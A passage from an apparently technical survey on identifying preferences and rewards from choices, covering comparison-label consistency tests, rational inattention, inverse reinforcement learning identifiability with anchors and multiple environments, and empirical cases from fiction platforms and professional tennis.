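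Their main theorem gives a lower bound. For an embedding with $d$ numbers, and any reward that never predicts a more lopsided vote than the averages themselves,

$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; 2e_d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_\delta^2\,\bar{P}_d^{\,\delta}, \qquad \ell_\delta = \log\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}.$$

The first term contains $e_d$, the mean squared difference between the true pooled probabilities and the averages. The second contains $\bar{P}_d^{\,\delta}$, the probability that three random answers form a cycle in which each beats the next at least $\tfrac12 + \delta$ of the time, with less weight on cycles that contain a very lopsided pair. If each larger embedding keeps all the distinctions of the smaller ones, then as the embedding grows, $e_d$ never increases and a lower bound on the cycle probability never decreases, though Dong and colleagues note that the probability itself might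 decrease.

The embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding grew in all four tests: simulated votes, joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgments of chatbot conversations. The total of the two was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size.

Richer embeddings don't rule out good rewards. A model can ignore the extra information and use the same scores as before, so its lowest possible total loss on the same comparisons can't be higher. In the three-answer example, the best reward gives all the answers the same score under either embedding, so the total loss is the same and the second feature only moves loss from one part to the other. Where the measured total rose, the cause must have been a limit on the allowed rewards or the way the researchers obtained them.

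The decomposition is still useful for testing. A coarse embedding can average away disagreement, so labels may pass a consistency test at one level of detail and fail it at another. More detail can reveal cycles if raters have compared the newly separated answers with each other, whereas describing a shopper's options in more detail can make her inconsistencies disappear. Researchers should therefore test the labels using the same distinctions that the reward model will make.

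Training the embedding and the reward together may not find a good balance. Dong and colleagues studied a process that repeatedly fits a reward and then shifts the supply of answers toward those with high scores. Neither source of loss is guaranteed to shrink from round to round, and the process can settle only when all remaining answers have the same score.

### Mistakes that costly attention can explain

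The tests so far use only labels. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, notes that standard choice data mix up what people want and what they perceive. An observer who also knows the facts the person was trying to perceive can learn more. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, use choices paired with those facts to work out exactly which patterns of mistakes a person could make if attention takes effort and she decides optimally how much to give.

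The test requires the probability of each choice in each true state, for several decisions with different payoffs. Suppose a rater judges whether answers contain errors, and half of them do. She earns 1 for each correct judgment in one task and 3 in another. The test has two parts.

The first, *no improving action switches*, requires each choice to be the best one given what she has learned. If 60 percent of the answers she calls correct contain errors, she would do better to call them incorrect, and the effort of paying attention, however great, cannot explain why she doesn't.

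The second, *no improving attention cycles*, compares tasks. Suppose she is right 90 percent of the time when a correct judgment pays 1, but only 70 percent when it pays 3. On average she earns $0.9 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 3 = 3.0$ from one judgment of each kind. Swapping her levels of care would earn her $0.7 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.4$ for the same total effort. No attention cost function that is the same for both tasks can explain this either.

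If she is instead more careful when the stakes are higher, she passes, even though she still makes mistakes. Her choices also bound the cost of the extra care. It must be at least 0.2, or she would have taken more care in the low-paying task, and at most 0.6, or she would have taken less in the high-paying one. In an earlier version of the paper (2014), Caplin and Dean report an experiment that collected data of this kind. In simple cases, people adjusted their attention to the incentives as the theory predicts.

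Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) show that the second condition is a special case of Afriat's inequalities, in which the unknown cost of attention replaces the unknown utility and all the multipliers $\lambda^t$ must be equal. The condition therefore constrains sums around a cycle, as the Bradley–Terry condition does, and is stricter than GARP.

The test can refute the theory because the experimenter knows the payoffs. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) applied the test to YouTube viewers, whose payoffs are unknown, in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*. They used about 140,000 videos published between 2007 and 2015 and treated the viewers of each of YouTube's 18 categories as one decision maker. The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after a day. The action was one of six kinds of response after two days,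 each combining many or few comments with a positive, neutral or negative balance of likes and dislikes.

They tested the categories in pairs, looking for utilities and an attention cost that would explain both. Of the 153 pairs, 45 passed, and these were all the pairs that can be formed from ten categories containing 90 percent of the videos. When they required the cost to be proportional to the amount of Shannon information, only two categories still passed. All 18 categories passed when they dropped the condition on attention, but the resulting utilities predicted behavior less accurately.

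The ten categories are weak evidence that viewers allocate attention rationally. A utility that is the same for every action satisfies the conditions as Hoiles and colleagues write them, whatever the data, just as Ng and Russell's all-zero reward makes every policy optimal. A group can fail the conditions only if a further restriction excludes such utilities, and how often groups fail depends on that restriction.

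The estimated utilities don't help much with prediction. For videos held back from the fitting, the response with the highest estimated utility was compared with the response most strongly associated with high or low view counts. The two agreed on whether there would be many or few comments in 15 of 18 cases. The rule that videos with many views get many comments would have been right in 16.

Hoiles and colleagues also conclude that users prefer to comment on popular videos. But a video with more viewers has more people who might comment, and in the same data, people commented slightly less per view on popular videos. The number of comments grows roughly as the number of views to the power of 0.88, so ten times as many views bring about 7.6 times as many comments.

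### How many labels a test needs

These conditions all apply to probabilities, which a researcher has to estimate from a limited number of labels. If a rater judges each pair once, every estimate is 0 or 100 percent and the log odds are infinite. The researcher can still look for a cycle in the rater's judgments, but finding one means little, because someone who likes three answers equally and picks at random from each pair will produce a cycle one time in four.

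Repeating the comparisons makes the test more sensitive, but only slowly. In the example where $B$ wrongly came first, the log odds around the cycle add up to 2.0, a large violation. With ten labels on each pair, the estimate of that sum has a standard error of about 1.3, and a test at the 5 percent level would miss the violation about two times in three. With 100 labels on each pair, the standard error falls to about 0.4 and the test would almost never miss it.

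Low attention makes the problem worse by increasing the number of labels needed. Xing calculates how many it takes to learn which of two answers is better, assuming that the rater has no default and that the researcher knows how attentive she is. If the answers' true rewards differ by 1, identifying the better one 95 percent of the time takes at least 4 labels when the attention multiplier is 1, and at least 325 when it is 0.1. When the multiplier is zero, no number of labels is enough.

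Tests of costly attention have the same difficulty. Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply Caplin and Dean's conditions to people who decide when to stop gathering evidence. Their main theorem assumes that the observer sees unlimited decisions from each person, and that at least two people have different costs for wrong decisions. Even then, passing the test shows only that each person did at least as well with her own strategy as she would have with any other observed person's, so all of them might have missed a better one. Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak derive separate tests for finite data, with limits on the probability of error.

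Researchers usually pool raters to get enough labels. The Chatbot Arena pairs had about 200 votes each only because many visitors contributed, and differences between those visitors could explain the cycles. Melo and colleagues' pooled test of card players had the same weakness. To find out whether one person's labels violate the Bradley–Terry model, a researcher might need that person to judge the same pair a hundred times, but long before the hundredth judgment the person would probably be remembering earlier answers instead of comparing the two again.

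## Observing the same reward in several environments

Choices that pass every consistency test usually still fit many rewards. Economists often narrow down the rewards by observing what people choose when their circumstances change and assuming that the change doesn't affect the reward itself. This assumption is called an exclusion restriction.

The same assumption supports forecasts. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when their conditions do, so a model that only summarizes how people behaved under an old policy can't predict what they will do under a new one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives this as the reason to look for the reward people actually have, even though many other rewards would reproduce their current behavior equally well.

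### Choices that affect later choices

Economists use *dynamic discrete choice* models when people repeatedly pick from a few options and each choice affects the next. In a well-known 1987 example, John Rust modeled how a bus company decides whether to replace an engine or keep running it. A new engine is expensive now but makes breakdowns less likely later.

In these models, an action's reward has two parts. One part, $r(s,a)$, depends on the state and the action. The other is a random shock that the person knows about and the observer doesn't, such as a mechanic being free that day. She picks the action with the highest total of its shock and its value $Q(s,a)$, which includes future rewards. If the shocks are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, then

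$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}.$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ before the shocks arrive, and $\beta$ is the discount factor (not the attention multiplier in Xing's model). The middle equation describes the standard noisy planner.

*Maximum causal entropy* inverse reinforcement learning has no hidden shocks. The person chooses the probabilities of her actions directly and gets a bonus for the *entropy* of her choice, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is higher the less predictable she is. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that this leads to the same three equations if the shocks in the other model have mean zero and scale one and the entropy bonus has weight one. The two models are then indistinguishable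 from any record of states and actions.

The proof uses the fact that when she picks an action, its shock is $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ on average. She takes a rare action only when its shock is large. Averaging the shocks of the chosen actions over all her choices gives exactly the entropy.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and in each a person can choose "stay" to remain there or "go" to move to the other. Being in B gives a reward of 1 per step, being in A gives 0, and $\beta$ is 0.9. She can reach the same states next from either one, so being in B is worth exactly 1 more than being in A. The log odds of choosing B as her next state are therefore 0.9, and she chooses it 71 percent of the time. The average shock is 0.34 when she chooses B and 1.24 when she chooses A. The overall average is 0.60, which is the entropy of a 71–29 split.

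The shared formula still leaves open whether the other 29 percent of her presses are mistakes.

### Rewards that one environment cannot tell apart

Now suppose we know her policy, the discount factor and the effects of both buttons, and want to find her reward. Take any function $h$ that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s).$$

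Her behavior stays the same because all her plans from a given state gain or lose the same amount. Entering a state adds the discounted value of $h$ at that state to her reward, and the next step subtracts the full value. Once discounted, these changes cancel along any path, leaving only $-h(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the state she started in.

For the noisy planner, these are the only rewards that fit. Kang credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002, and to Cao and colleagues, who proved it for inverse reinforcement learning. Counting the unknowns makes the result plausible. The example has four rewards, one for each button in each state, but her policy gives us only two probabilities, so $h(A)$ and $h(B)$ are left free. If we also didn't know her discount factor or what she believed about the buttons, there would be nine unknowns. Even more rewards fit a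 perfect planner. Someone who always heads for B would do so whether the reward there was 1 or 100, whereas we can tell how much the noisy planner cares from her 71 percent.

Setting $h(A) = 0$ and $h(B) = 10$ gives the altered reward in this table.

| State and button | True reward | Altered reward | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | −1.24 |
| A, go | 0 | 9 | −0.34 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 | −0.34 |
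| B, go | 1 | −9 | −1.24 |

With the altered reward, a perfect planner still goes from A to B and stays there, and a noisy one still chooses B 71 percent of the time. The two rewards lead to different behavior if the buttons swap effects in A, so that "stay" leads to B and "go" leaves the planner in A. With the true reward, a perfect planner then presses "stay" to get to B. With the altered reward, it keeps pressing "go" and remains in A forever, where it earns nothing by the true reward but collects the advance of 9 at every step and never reaches B, where it would have to repay. If it starts in B, it gives up 9 to get back to A.

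The swap causes trouble because the altered reward attaches the advance to a button. If the advance were instead attached to arriving in B, the swap would do no harm. Cao and colleagues note that rewards altered in this second way lead to the same optimal behavior as the original reward in every environment, a result that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. But behavior before the swap doesn't show whether she likes pressing "go" in A or likes where it takes her.

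The last column is the reward $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which also fitted the commuter's behavior and belongs to the same class, with $h$ equal to the true value function $V$. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* checks that it fits by setting the value of every state to zero. The exponentials of the rewards are then the action probabilities, which sum to 1, and the logarithm of that sum is 0, matching the assumed value. Because this calculation doesn't use the effects of the actions, the log-policy reward predicts that her probability of pressing each button in a given state will be the same in any environment.

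### Fixing one action's reward

The most common way to choose between these rewards is to assume we already know the reward of one action in each state, called the *anchor action*. In Rust's study, the anchor action was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model. Hotz and Miller (1993) and Magnac and Thesmar showed how to find all the other rewards once the anchor action's reward is known.

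First, differences in $Q$ between actions in the same state equal the log odds of choosing one over the other. Second, if $a_s$ is the anchor action in state $s$, rearranging the model's equations gives

$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - \log \pi(a_s \mid s).$$

We know everything here except $V$. With one such equation for each state, we can solve for all the values. Each remaining reward is then the action's $Q$ minus the discounted value of the state it leads to.

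Suppose we know that "stay" has a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. She stays in A 29 percent of the time, so $V(A) = 0.9\,V(A) + 1.24$, and $V(A)$ is 12.4. In B the equation is $V(B) = 1 + 0.9\,V(B) + 0.34$, so $V(B)$ is 13.4. The calculated rewards for "go" are then 0 in A and 1 in B, which is correct.

An analyst might find it just as natural to assume that staying put has zero reward in both states. Then $V(B)$ is 3.4, and the rewards for "go" are 9 in A and −9 in B. This is the altered reward from the table, which leaves the agent stuck in A after the swap. The analyst could therefore reach it with a standard method and a plausible anchor, and it would fit the data perfectly.

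Kang describes the anchor as a normalization that fixes a reference point without restricting which preferences the model can represent. This is true as long as the environment doesn't change, because for any anchor, some $h$ makes it correct. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can make predictions about new environments wrong. The example supports them, and economists usually want the reward in order to predict behavior in new environments. An anchor needs a justification from outside the data, which an engine's price has. *Efficient Inference* also allows a looser anchor, the average reward in each state under some known policy, but that average has to be correct too.

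The method also requires knowing what the person believes. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that she knows the true probabilities of each action's outcomes. Some newer methods use recorded transitions directly instead of modeling these probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations implicitly.

The inferred reward also depends on the discount factor. If we use the correct anchors but assume that $\beta$ is 0.5, we wrongly infer that pressing "go" in A is worth 0.8 in itself, because we attribute the effect of her patience to a liking for the button. Analysts usually take the discount factor as known, although Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that it can be inferred from the data, given rational expectations and some restrictions on the reward.

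### A second environment

Instead of assuming an anchor, we can observe the same person in a second environment. Suppose the two buttons swap effects in A, she knows about the swap, and we watch her before and after it. From A, she heads for B 71 percent of the time both before and after, pressing "go" before the swap and "stay" after it. In B, where nothing has changed, she presses "stay" 71 percent of the time in both periods.

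Let $D$ be the extra value of being in B rather than A. In B, the log odds of "stay" are her liking for that button over the other, plus $0.9D$. Neither these log odds nor her liking changes with the swap, so $D$ is the same before and after it. In A, the log odds of "go" are her liking for "go" plus $0.9D$ before the swap, and the same liking minus $0.9D$ after it. We observe 0.9 and −0.9, so her liking for "go" is 0 and $D$ is 1. Substituting $D = 1$ into the expression for B shows that she doesn't care about the buttons there either. Her only reward is therefore 1 for being in B, and we found it without any anchor.

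Cao and colleagues prove this in general for the noisy planner. Two environments identify the reward up to a constant if they differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factors. Marking the second environment with a tilde, "enough" means that

$$h(s) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] = \tilde h(s) - \tilde\beta\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde h(s')] \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

holds only if $h$ or $\tilde h$ is the same in every state. In other words, there is no way to alter the reward that goes unnoticed in both environments. The observations can also come from two people, if they have the same reward.

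Some pairs of environments fail this condition. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a world in which the next state is random whatever the person does. Someone who loves one of the states then behaves just like someone who is indifferent to all of them. If we disconnected both buttons and let a coin decide the next state, she would press each half the time, and we would learn nothing more from a second world with a biased coin. But we learn a lot by comparing a disconnected world with the original one, because her even split shows that she doesn't care about the buttons themselves, so any preference she shows when they work must be about where they lead.

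Environments that barely differ satisfy the condition but are of little practical use. If the buttons in A swapped on only one press in a hundred, her rate of pressing "go" there would fall from 71.1 to 70.8 percent. Detecting that drop would take more than a hundred thousand presses in each environment. Cao and colleagues warn that the estimated reward is unstable in such cases.

A deadline can take the place of a second environment. On the last step, her choice has no later consequences, so it shows only what she thinks of the buttons. With the true reward she would press each button in A half the time, and with the altered reward she would almost always press "go". On the step before, she would head for B 71 percent of the time, as usual. Comparing the two steps separates her liking for the buttons from her liking for B. Kim and colleagues work out when this is possible in worlds without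 chance. The method assumes that the reward stays the same as the deadline approaches, which is doubtful for someone who gets anxious or tired.

A second environment can also refute the model, since Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for cases where no reward fits both environments. Suppose that after the swap she still headed from A to B 71 percent of the time, but pressed each button equally often in B. Her behavior in A and B before the swap implies a difference of about 1.05 between the rewards for staying in B and staying in A, while her behavior afterward implies a difference of about 0.15. Either her reward changed or she isn't this kind of planner. With only one environment, the log-policy reward would have fitted whatever she did.

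As with price-dependent utility, the test disappears if the reward may differ between environments, because a separate log-policy reward then fits each one.

### Readers who can leave

Machine learning researchers have also tried to learn the split between the reward and $h$ from a single environment. *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, trains a network to distinguish recorded behavior from a machine's imitation, while the machine is trained to make the two harder to distinguish. The network's score has the form $g + \beta h(s') - h(s)$, where $g$ is meant to recover the reward and $h$ to absorb everything specific to the environment. In one test, a simulated four-legged ant lost the use of two legs. An ordinary imitator failed completely, but a machine trained on $g$ learned a new way to crawl.

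Kang shows that even if training succeeds perfectly, the score it finds is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which an observer could get by counting how often the person takes each action. Extracting the reward from this score requires assuming that the reward depends only on the state, that chance plays no part in transitions, and that the states are suitably connected. In the two-state example, the first assumption means that she can't care about the buttons themselves. This can be tested, because she must then choose B equally often from both states. If she went to B from A 71 percent of the time but stayed in B only 60 percent of the time, no reward that depends only on the state would fit.

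*Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the adversarial method to groups of households, with changes in electricity use as the actions. Its reward term depends on the action as well as the state, so Fu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply. The study sensibly treats the result as a compact description of the households' behavior, not as a direct measure of their preferences.

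Readers of serialized fiction bear the cost of an episode only if they choose to pay for it, so the reward can't depend only on the state. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, therefore combined the adversarial method with an anchor. They used 15 months of reading and payment records from a fiction platform and included the text of the chapters in the state. Their anchor was leaving the story, which they assumed gives zero reward, both immediately and afterward.

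Suppose readers can only read on or leave, and 5 percent leave at one episode and 10 percent at the next. Leaving has a $Q$ of 0, so the $Q$ of reading on is the log odds of doing so, $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.94. The value of reaching the next episode is $-\log 0.10$, or 2.30. With a discount factor of 0.9, the immediate reward for reading on is $2.94 - 0.9 \times 2.30$, or about 0.87. The remaining 2.07 is the discounted value of reaching the next episode.

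Two groups of readers did most of the reading and made nearly all the purchases. One mostly paid to read on at once, and the other mostly waited until episodes became free. Lee and colleagues then used the estimated rewards to predict behavior under other pricing rules. According to Rawat and Rust, they found that making weaker episodes free and charging for the most engaging ones would raise revenue while keeping people reading. Making a weak episode free can lead readers who are willing to pay a lot to buy more later, because free access helps them get past that episode.

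The anchor may be unreliable. What a reader does after stopping may be worth a different amount on a commute than at bedtime. Stopping may also be unpleasant in itself if the episode ends on a cliffhanger. Suppose this lowers the reader's reward by 1. The method would instead add 1 to the reward for reading on from the cliffhanger and subtract 0.9 from the reward for reading the episode before it. These inferred rewards would fit the readers' behavior equally well, but they could give wrong predictions about a new pricing rule.

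Simulations and real changes in the environment could both help. In a simulation, researchers know the reward because they wrote it. The *Serialized-Content Example* in the documentation for the econirl software package checks an estimator of this type on artificial readers who can read, wait or leave. This tests the calculation but can't show that real readers get zero reward from leaving. *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, by Lee, Kumar and Sudhir, studies a natural experiment in which a platform shortened the wait for free episodes by different amounts, across 10,000 series and over a million users. Shorter waits increased reading. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, while drastic ones could reduce paid reading. A reward estimated under the old waiting times should predict these changes if it is right and readers plan as the model assumes.

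### The planner is still an assumption

Readers and viewers may not plan that way. In *Just One More Clip*, Bao (2025) studied a US drama series made of minute-long videos and found that viewers watched 23 more episodes (82 percent more) and spent $5.51 more than they intended. In Bao's model, each decision to continue comes with a temptation that lasts 6.6 minutes on average, so very short episodes trigger it repeatedly. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) likewise models people who spend a long time on a platform and get very little out of it. If fiction readers are like this, anchoring the reward for leaving at zero would still produce a unique reward, but temptation would be counted as enjoyment.

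Observing more environments doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the person in the two-state example wants to be in B but doesn't notice that the buttons in A have swapped, so she keeps pressing "go" there 71 percent of the time. An analyst who assumes she knows what the buttons do can apply Cao and colleagues' theorem, because the two environments differ enough. The theorem gives the log-policy reward as the only answer, up to a constant. The analyst concludes that she likes pressing "go" in A and "stay" in B, and doesn't care about being in B. The data are perfect and the calculation is correct, but the assumption about her planner is false, and checking that some reward fits both environments doesn't reveal the error.

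Observing more environments cannot rule out some other planners. A person who wants to avoid B but favors worse actions exactly as strongly as the noisy planner favors better ones will behave, in every environment, like a noisy planner who wants to be at B. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's sign flip, applied to the noisy planner. The planner that ignores the reward also fits the behavior in every environment.

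Even within the standard family, we can't tell from the data how noisy her choices are, because doubling both her shocks and her rewards would leave her behavior unchanged. *Efficient Inference* therefore fixes the amount of noise at 1 and measures rewards in those units. This does little harm when we study one person, but we can't easily compare a careful person with a careless one, because the careless one will seem to care less about everything even if both have the same reward.

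The results about anchors and environments identify the reward only if the person follows the noisy planner and their beliefs and discount factor are known, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies.

### Anchors and environments for comparison labels

A rater's choice between two answers usually has no later consequences for the rater, which is like setting $\beta$ to 0. The equivalent rewards are then $r(s,a) - h(s)$, where $s$ is the prompt and $a$ is the answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labels determine the reward differences between answers to the same prompt, but not between answers to different prompts. Comparisons across prompts aren't needed to choose the best answer to each prompt, but they are needed to decide which prompts an AI system handles worst, or whether an average score has improved after the mix of prompts changed.

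An anchor would fix this. Raters could compare each answer with no answer, much as readers compare the next episode with leaving. But the value of no answer varies by prompt. It is a nuisance when someone asks for a recipe, and may be the best response when someone asks how to make a poison. Money would work better in some ways. If raters chose between an answer and a small payment, the rewards for different prompts would share a scale, provided that a given sum is worth the same to each rater. This would work best for raters who need the answers, because a rater with no use for a recipe would take the money however good the recipe was.

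The original difficulty returns when raters label only parts of a longer task. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters judge a clip by the rewards within it. Suppose a rater sees two one-step clips that start in A, one in which a machine presses "go" and one in which it presses "stay". Both earn 0. A rater who thinks ahead will prefer "go" because it leads to B, and a method that ignores this will assign a reward to pressing "go" itself. That reward will be wrong if the buttons swap. Researchers could ask raters to ignore what comes next, or show them clips that run to the end of the task.

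A second environment is harder to find for labels, because there are no transitions to change. Researchers can instead change how easy the answers are to judge. In Xing's model, the log odds of a label are a default plus attention times the difference in reward. Suppose raters compare two computer programs, and 70 percent prefer the first. When the raters also see the results of running each program, 62 percent prefer the first. If the results raise attention and leave the default unchanged, the second program must have the higher reward, even though most raters prefer the first in both cases. If the first program had the higher reward, more attention would have widened its lead.

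That conclusion depends entirely on the exclusion restriction, which is that showing raters the test results changes only how closely they look. The results might also give raters a new habit, such as picking whichever program produced more output. Other changes would alter the reward itself. If raters learn that an answer is for a child rather than a doctor, they should prefer a different one, so comparing the two sets of labels would tell us little about either. Researchers can assign the test results to raters at random, which rules out the possibility that different kinds of people saw them, but random assignment can't show that the exclusion restriction holds.

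## Measuring human error where the reward is known

Observing more environments helps only if the assumed planner is right. Another strategy is to study the planner first, in a situation where the person's reward is known, and then use what we learn to interpret choices where the reward is unknown. If we know what someone wants, any gap between what they do and the best they could have done must come from the planner.

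### Paying people to want something

Vernon Smith, a founder of experimental economics, found a simple way to fix a person's reward. In a laboratory market, the experimenter promises a buyer $5 for a token that is otherwise useless. The token is worth $5 to her, whatever her tastes. Smith called this *induced value* and set out the conditions for it in articles published in 1976 and 1982. The buyer must always want more money, her payment must depend on what she does, and the payment must outweigh her other motives during the experiment, such as relieving boredom or beating the other players.

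Payments can also change the reward, so an experimenter can see what the same planner does with several rewards. Suppose a researcher offers the commuter a bonus worth 5 each time she catches the 8:10. If she knows how long the walk takes, catching the train is now worth 7 and the extra five minutes at home only 3, so she starts leaving at 7:55. If she wrongly expects to catch the train by leaving at 8:00, the bonus gives her no reason to leave earlier, and she keeps missing it. A bonus below 1 would be too small to distinguish the two cases, because she would leave at 8:00 in both.

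### Bets that reveal a mistake and a taste

Induced values fix the whole reward, but Kőszegi and Rabin argued in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) that a much weaker assumption can be enough to infer both tastes and mistakes from choices. They point out that economists need assumptions beyond choice even if people are perfectly rational. Someone who always chooses cake over a painful death might still be happiest if death were her only option. Economists have to rule this out by common sense, because none of her choices can show how she would feel about having no choice.

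Their main example is a woman who bets on a fair coin.

| Flips she has seen | Bet she chooses | Bet she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 if heads, 120 if tails | 120 if heads, 85 if tails |
| None | 120 if heads, 90 if tails | 85 if heads, 120 if tails |
| Three heads | 85 if heads, 120 if tails | 120 if heads, 90 if tails |
| Three tails | 120 if heads, 85 if tails | 90 if heads, 120 if tails |

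Before any flips, she takes whichever bet pays more in total, which is sensible with a fair coin. After three heads, she chooses a bet that pays 30 more than the alternative if the next flip is tails but 35 less if it is heads. If she prefers more money to less, she must think tails is more likely. If every unit of money is worth the same to her, she must put the chance of tails above 35/65, or about 54 percent. After three tails, she makes the mirror-image choice. Her beliefs are wrong because past flips don't affect the next one. This is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that after a run of one side the other is due.

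Now let the prizes be fruit. After three heads, she prefers 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. After three tails, she prefers 4 oranges on heads and 4 apples on tails to 5 apples on heads and 5 oranges on tails. If she has seen no flips, she takes the bet with 5 of each fruit in both comparisons. An analyst who assumes that she judges the coin correctly can't explain why she gives up a fruit for the same even chance of apples or oranges. The gambler's fallacy explains that she gives up a fruit to get oranges on the side she thinks is due, so she must like oranges more than apples.

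How much more she must value oranges than apples depends on the size of her mistake. Suppose each extra orange is worth as much to her as the last, and likewise for apples. If she thinks tails has a 60 percent chance after three heads, her choice implies that an orange is worth at least 3.5 apples to her. If she thinks it has a 70 percent chance, the minimum falls to about 1.8 apples.

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, describe a way to measure such a belief exactly. The experimenter draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1. The woman then chooses between a bet that pays a dollar with probability $1-r$ if the coin lands tails and one that pays a dollar with probability $r$ if it lands heads. If she believes that tails has probability $b$, her chance of winning is $b(1-r)$ with the first bet and $(1-b)r$ with the second, so betting on tails is better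 whenever $r$ is below $b$. The value of $r$ at which she switches to heads therefore equals $b$.

The inference assumes that money is worth the same to her whether the coin lands heads or tails. Someone who simply enjoyed betting on tails after a run of heads would place the same bets. Köszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky", which seems fair for coins. But the assumption can easily fail when people already have something at stake. An investor may bet that the stock market will fall because she would need the money if it did, even if she doesn't expect it to.

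The conclusion about fruit needs another assumption, that she has the same false beliefs about the coin when the prize is fruit.

### What tennis players believe about their serves

In professional sport, the players' aim seems clear without an experimenter to set it. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studies how top players choose whether to serve to the receiver's left, right or body. It assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. Rawat and Rust explain that we can infer the server's beliefs from choices if we know the reward and place some restrictions on how beliefs vary between situations.

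A tennis server has to vary the direction of his serve to stay unpredictable. In equilibrium, every direction he uses must give him the same chance of winning, because otherwise he should use the better one more. For ten pairings of elite players, Anderson and colleagues estimated how often serves in each direction landed in and how often the server won the rally that followed, allowing these chances to depend on where he had aimed before. The directions were not equally good. Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 92 percent by choosing the best direction for each serve, if Djokovic had not adapted.

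To infer beliefs, Anderson and colleagues asked what chances of success would make the players' serves sensible. A server who keeps mixing two directions must think they are about equally good, even if one wins more often. The inferred beliefs also depend on how far ahead he plans. The researchers fitted three models, in which he considers only the next serve, the current point (including a possible second serve), or the whole game. The table shows how often the server would expect to win a service game under each model.

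| Server and receiver | Games actually won | Next serve | Current point | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 81% | 81% | 64% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 72% | 72% | 58% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 85% | 85% | 80% |

If Nadal plans for the whole game, his serves to Federer imply that he is far too pessimistic. If he plans only for the current point, his overall expectation is about right, but he is wrong about which directions work best. The whole-game model usually fitted badly, and Anderson and colleagues conclude that players lose games mainly because of false beliefs rather than an inability to optimize. So even with a known reward, they had to assume one part of the planner to infer another. Their estimates of beliefs are also a compromise, because each model uses the same probabilities to explain both where a player serves and how the points turn out.

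The gains from better serving are probably smaller than Anderson and colleagues estimate. A strategy that picks the directions with the best estimated results will pick some that did well by luck. Sampras, for example, opened eight games by serving to Agassi's body and won all eight. Anderson and colleagues tested their strategies on 500 random variations of the estimates, and most of the gains survived. But the variations were centered on the same estimates used to design the strategies, so this doesn't remove the effect of luck. It would be better to test the strategies on matches left out of the estimation.

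Other researchers disagree that there is much of a mistake to explain. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) analyzed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to what equilibrium predicts. Anderson and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two findings to the allowance their own test makes for earlier serves. Without that allowance, their test rejects equal chances of winning a point for only two of the ten pairings.

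### Do players only want to win?

The reward is also open to doubt. Servers choose how much risk to take as well as where to aim, and a riskier serve is harder to return but more likely to miss. Klaassen and Magnus (2009), in *The efficiency of top agents*, found that players at Wimbledon did not choose the best level of risk, and treated this as inefficiency. They estimated that an efficient strategy would raise the chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points for men and 3.2 for women.

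In *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, Dupuy (2026) instead assumes that players choose perfectly but enjoy winning points through rallies, which would explain why they serve cautiously. Dupuy estimates that 119 of 151 players value a point won in a rally more than one won with the serve alone, although the result is statistically significant for only 76 of them. Dupuy also estimates that without this preference, players' chance of winning a match would rise by 2.4 percentage points and their expected prize money at the US Open by $33,000. Cautious serving can therefore be explained either by a flawed planner with a simple reward, as in Klaassen and Magnus, or by a perfect planner with a richer reward.

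Dupuy offers evidence from outside the matches. Players often say they want to enjoy themselves on court, and top players spend about 90 percent of their training time on rallies, although servers win roughly 45 percent of their points with serves that don't come back. This is weak support, because rallies may need more practice. A better test would compare ordinary points with points that could decide a match. A taste for rallies should matter less when more is at stake, but a mistaken belief about the best level of risk could matter just as much.

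### Learning the planner from data

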